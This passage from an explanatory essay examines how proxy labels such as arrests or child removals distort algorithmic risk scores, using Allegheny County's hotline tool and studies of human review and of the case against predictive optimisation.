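They had to supply even more of the answer in a simulation of arrests and crime. In the simulation, arrests in a neighbourhood rise with the level of policing, partly because more police make more arrests and partly because there may be more crime there. The arrest data reveal only the total effect of policing:

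total effect = *d* + *c* × *g*

where *d* is the direct effect of policing on arrests, *c* is the relationship between policing and crime, and *g* is the effect of crime on arrests. A total of 0.3 could mean that crime is unrelated to policing (*d* = 0.3, *c* = 0) or closely related to it (*d* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5, *g* = 0.4). As with an annual income total, more data of the same kind can't separate the parts.

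The measurement model outperformed both ordinary models in this simulation, but its priors for *c* and *g* were narrow ranges centred on the true values. When the researchers gave it a wrong value for *c*, its errors again depended on where people lived. They say it may be unrealistic to expect anyone to know these values for real-world crime.

The model is still useful when *c* is unknown, because an analyst can run it with several plausible values and see whether the same people come out as high risk. If they don't, the data can't support the decision. An ordinary model trained on arrests also relies on an assumption about *c*, but nobody has to state it. Correcting labels for each group may also require a model to use race or another protected characteristic, which can break legal rules on equal treatment.

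### Whether human reviewers notice

Agencies often respond to criticism of a model by promising that a person will make the final decision. A reviewer can ask questions and use information that isn't in the model, so in principle they could notice that the model is predicting the wrong thing.

Few experiments on human review have examined proxy errors. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, reviewed 72 studies, published mostly between 2018 and 2022, of people making decisions with the help of predictions. In 66, the researchers treated the label as the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and used tasks in which the decision didn't affect the outcome. In one, for example, participants estimated the number of jelly beans in a picture. Only one of the other six, about identifying toxic comments, examined the difference between a label and its target.

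Estimating jelly beans is a poor test of this problem because there is a correct number, so a participant who rejects a correct estimate has made a mistake. A judge who rejects an accurate prediction of re-arrest may be right about reoffending, but a study that scores decisions by re-arrest would still count the rejection as a mistake. According to Guerdan and colleagues, no experiment had separated justified doubts about a badly chosen target from a general dislike of algorithms.

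The best evidence from real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's hotline tool, which was introduced in August 2016 and scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

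Staff took the tool into account. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the correct calculation would have marked as mandatory. They also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. Their judgment seems to have been sound, since more than half of the investigations in the first group led the agency to open a case for the family, compared with 15% in the second.

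They were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked only because of the fault. Some of the families in the second group may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still look at the original records, which showed a family's history even if the tool had counted it as zero. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. It isn't clear that people who had always worked with the score would do as well.

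These results don't show that staff can detect a badly chosen target. The fault affected the inputs, and the researchers judged each displayed score against the one the same model should have produced from correct inputs. If removal from home is a poor measure of harm, the corrected score has that weakness too. In most of this analysis, a worker who rightly ignored a high score because the child was safe would look like someone who had missed a dangerous case.

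### Immediate danger and later removal

Hotline staff may also be judging a different risk from the one the tool predicts. Social workers consider whether a child is in immediate danger, while the tool predicts events over a longer period, such as a removal up to two years later. Guerdan and colleagues cite field research on this difference by Kawakami and colleagues, published in 2022 as *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*.

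Suppose a caller reports that a toddler is alone in a flat tonight. The tool may give the report a low score because the family has just moved to the county and has almost no file. Another caller reports that a teenager has missed some school. The tool may give this report a high score because the family has a long file, although nothing suggests that the teenager is in danger this week. A worker who investigates only the first report disagrees with the tool in both cases, and could be right in both.

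The number of times staff override a tool is therefore a poor measure of the quality of either. A manager who wants consistent decisions may see overrides as resistance and press staff to follow the score. Guerdan and colleagues cite the same field research as evidence of this kind of pressure. If staff give in, they will pay less attention to immediate danger, which the tool was not trained to assess. The county could reduce the conflict by telling staff exactly what the score predicts and over what period, and by recording the reason for each override. It could then check within days or weeks whether overrides based on immediate danger were right.

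Reviewers may not notice a mismatch, especially if a system appears to reason as they do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, delay, fairness and strategy, and to predict what a generative AI system would choose on a person's behalf. Participants were paid partly according to their answers. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's choice. They also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had. The experiment didn't involve reviewing official decisions, but a caseworker with the same tendency might assume that "risk" in a tool's output means what they mean by it.

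An agency might instead use a language model as the reviewer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's questions to language models that researchers use to judge the output of other systems. These models' verdicts are also measurements, so someone must check what they measure. A language model that reads the same tax total or list of arrests as the first system has no additional evidence about the target, so its agreement would add little support for the first system's result.

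### Using the proxy only to start an inquiry

A proxy does less damage if it only determines whom the agency looks at next. The diabetes model, for example, chooses people for a blood test, which measures the disease directly. Someone the model wrongly selects has an unnecessary blood test, but isn't treated for a disease they don't have.

This depends on the follow-up producing evidence about the target, as a visit does when it shows whether a child is safe. The follow-up should use a source that doesn't share the proxy's faults, as HMRC's payroll check does, and whoever assesses the evidence should not know the score.

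Writing to people before billing them doesn't protect those who don't reply if the agency treats silence as confirmation. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 200 of whom owe money, and 60% don't reply to its letter, about the same share as in the Australian trial of 2015. If people who owe money are as likely to ignore the letter as people who don't, the agency will bill 120 non-repliers who owe money and 480 who don't, even if it settles every case correctly when someone replies. Of the non-repliers it bills, 80% owe nothing, the same share as among everyone it flagged.

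Even if debtors are much more likely to ignore the letter, most of the people the agency bills can owe nothing. If 80% of debtors ignore it, compared with 55% of the others, the agency will bill 160 people who owe money and 440 who don't. So when someone doesn't reply, the agency has to get the missing records itself or close the case.

Inquiries also burden the people being investigated. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, 21% of investigations led to a new case and 23% connected the report to a case that was already open. The other 56% ended without the agency providing services. Those families had a social worker come to their home to find out whether they were harming their children. That burden may be acceptable for the sake of finding children in danger, but it is much greater than the burden of a blood test.

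Limiting a proxy to this role also does not help people the proxy misses, such as uninsured people whose risk a diabetes model underestimates. When selection brings a benefit, the main harm is being overlooked, and an agency can detect it only by checking some people the model did not select.

### The argument for not automating

Some critics, including Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2022), think these remedies are not enough for certain decisions. The paper questions the legitimacy of algorithms that make decisions about people by maximising predictive accuracy. In these critics' view, some targets are so hard to measure that no available label is good enough to automate decisions about them. Predicting the label more accurately wouldn't help, and neither would a statistical correction, because nobody has the outside knowledge the correction needs.

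Crime is the strongest example. Mikhaeil and colleagues, who propose a correction method, write that criminal behaviour is "virtually impossible to quantify" and that predictions from arrests always depend on prior assumptions about that behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should also consider the consequences of using a measurement, and shouldn't use it where doing so would compromise values they want to uphold. In a bail hearing, the consequence is that someone may go to jail.

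The usual reply is that officials rely on proxies too. A judge without a risk score still looks at past arrests, and a hotline worker without one still judges a family from a stranger's phone call and old records. In Allegheny County, the share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63% before the county had its tool to 56% afterwards. This suggests that the tool helped staff choose which families to visit, although the same agency decides who gets services, and the researchers couldn't rule out the effects of every other change over the period.

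The reply is right that automation should be compared with officials rather than with perfect knowledge, but this doesn't show that automation is better. A judge who sees a list of arrests can ask what happened on each occasion, whereas a model trained on arrests will apply the same assumption to every defendant. Officials can also share a prejudice, which is often harder to examine than a formula. Finding out whether officials or models do better requires comparing both with a closer measure of the target in at least a sample of cases.

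The case against automating a decision seems strong when no such sample is possible and a mistake could make someone lose their freedom or their children. The case is much weaker for benefits that depend on earnings, because employers' payroll records can often supply the sample.
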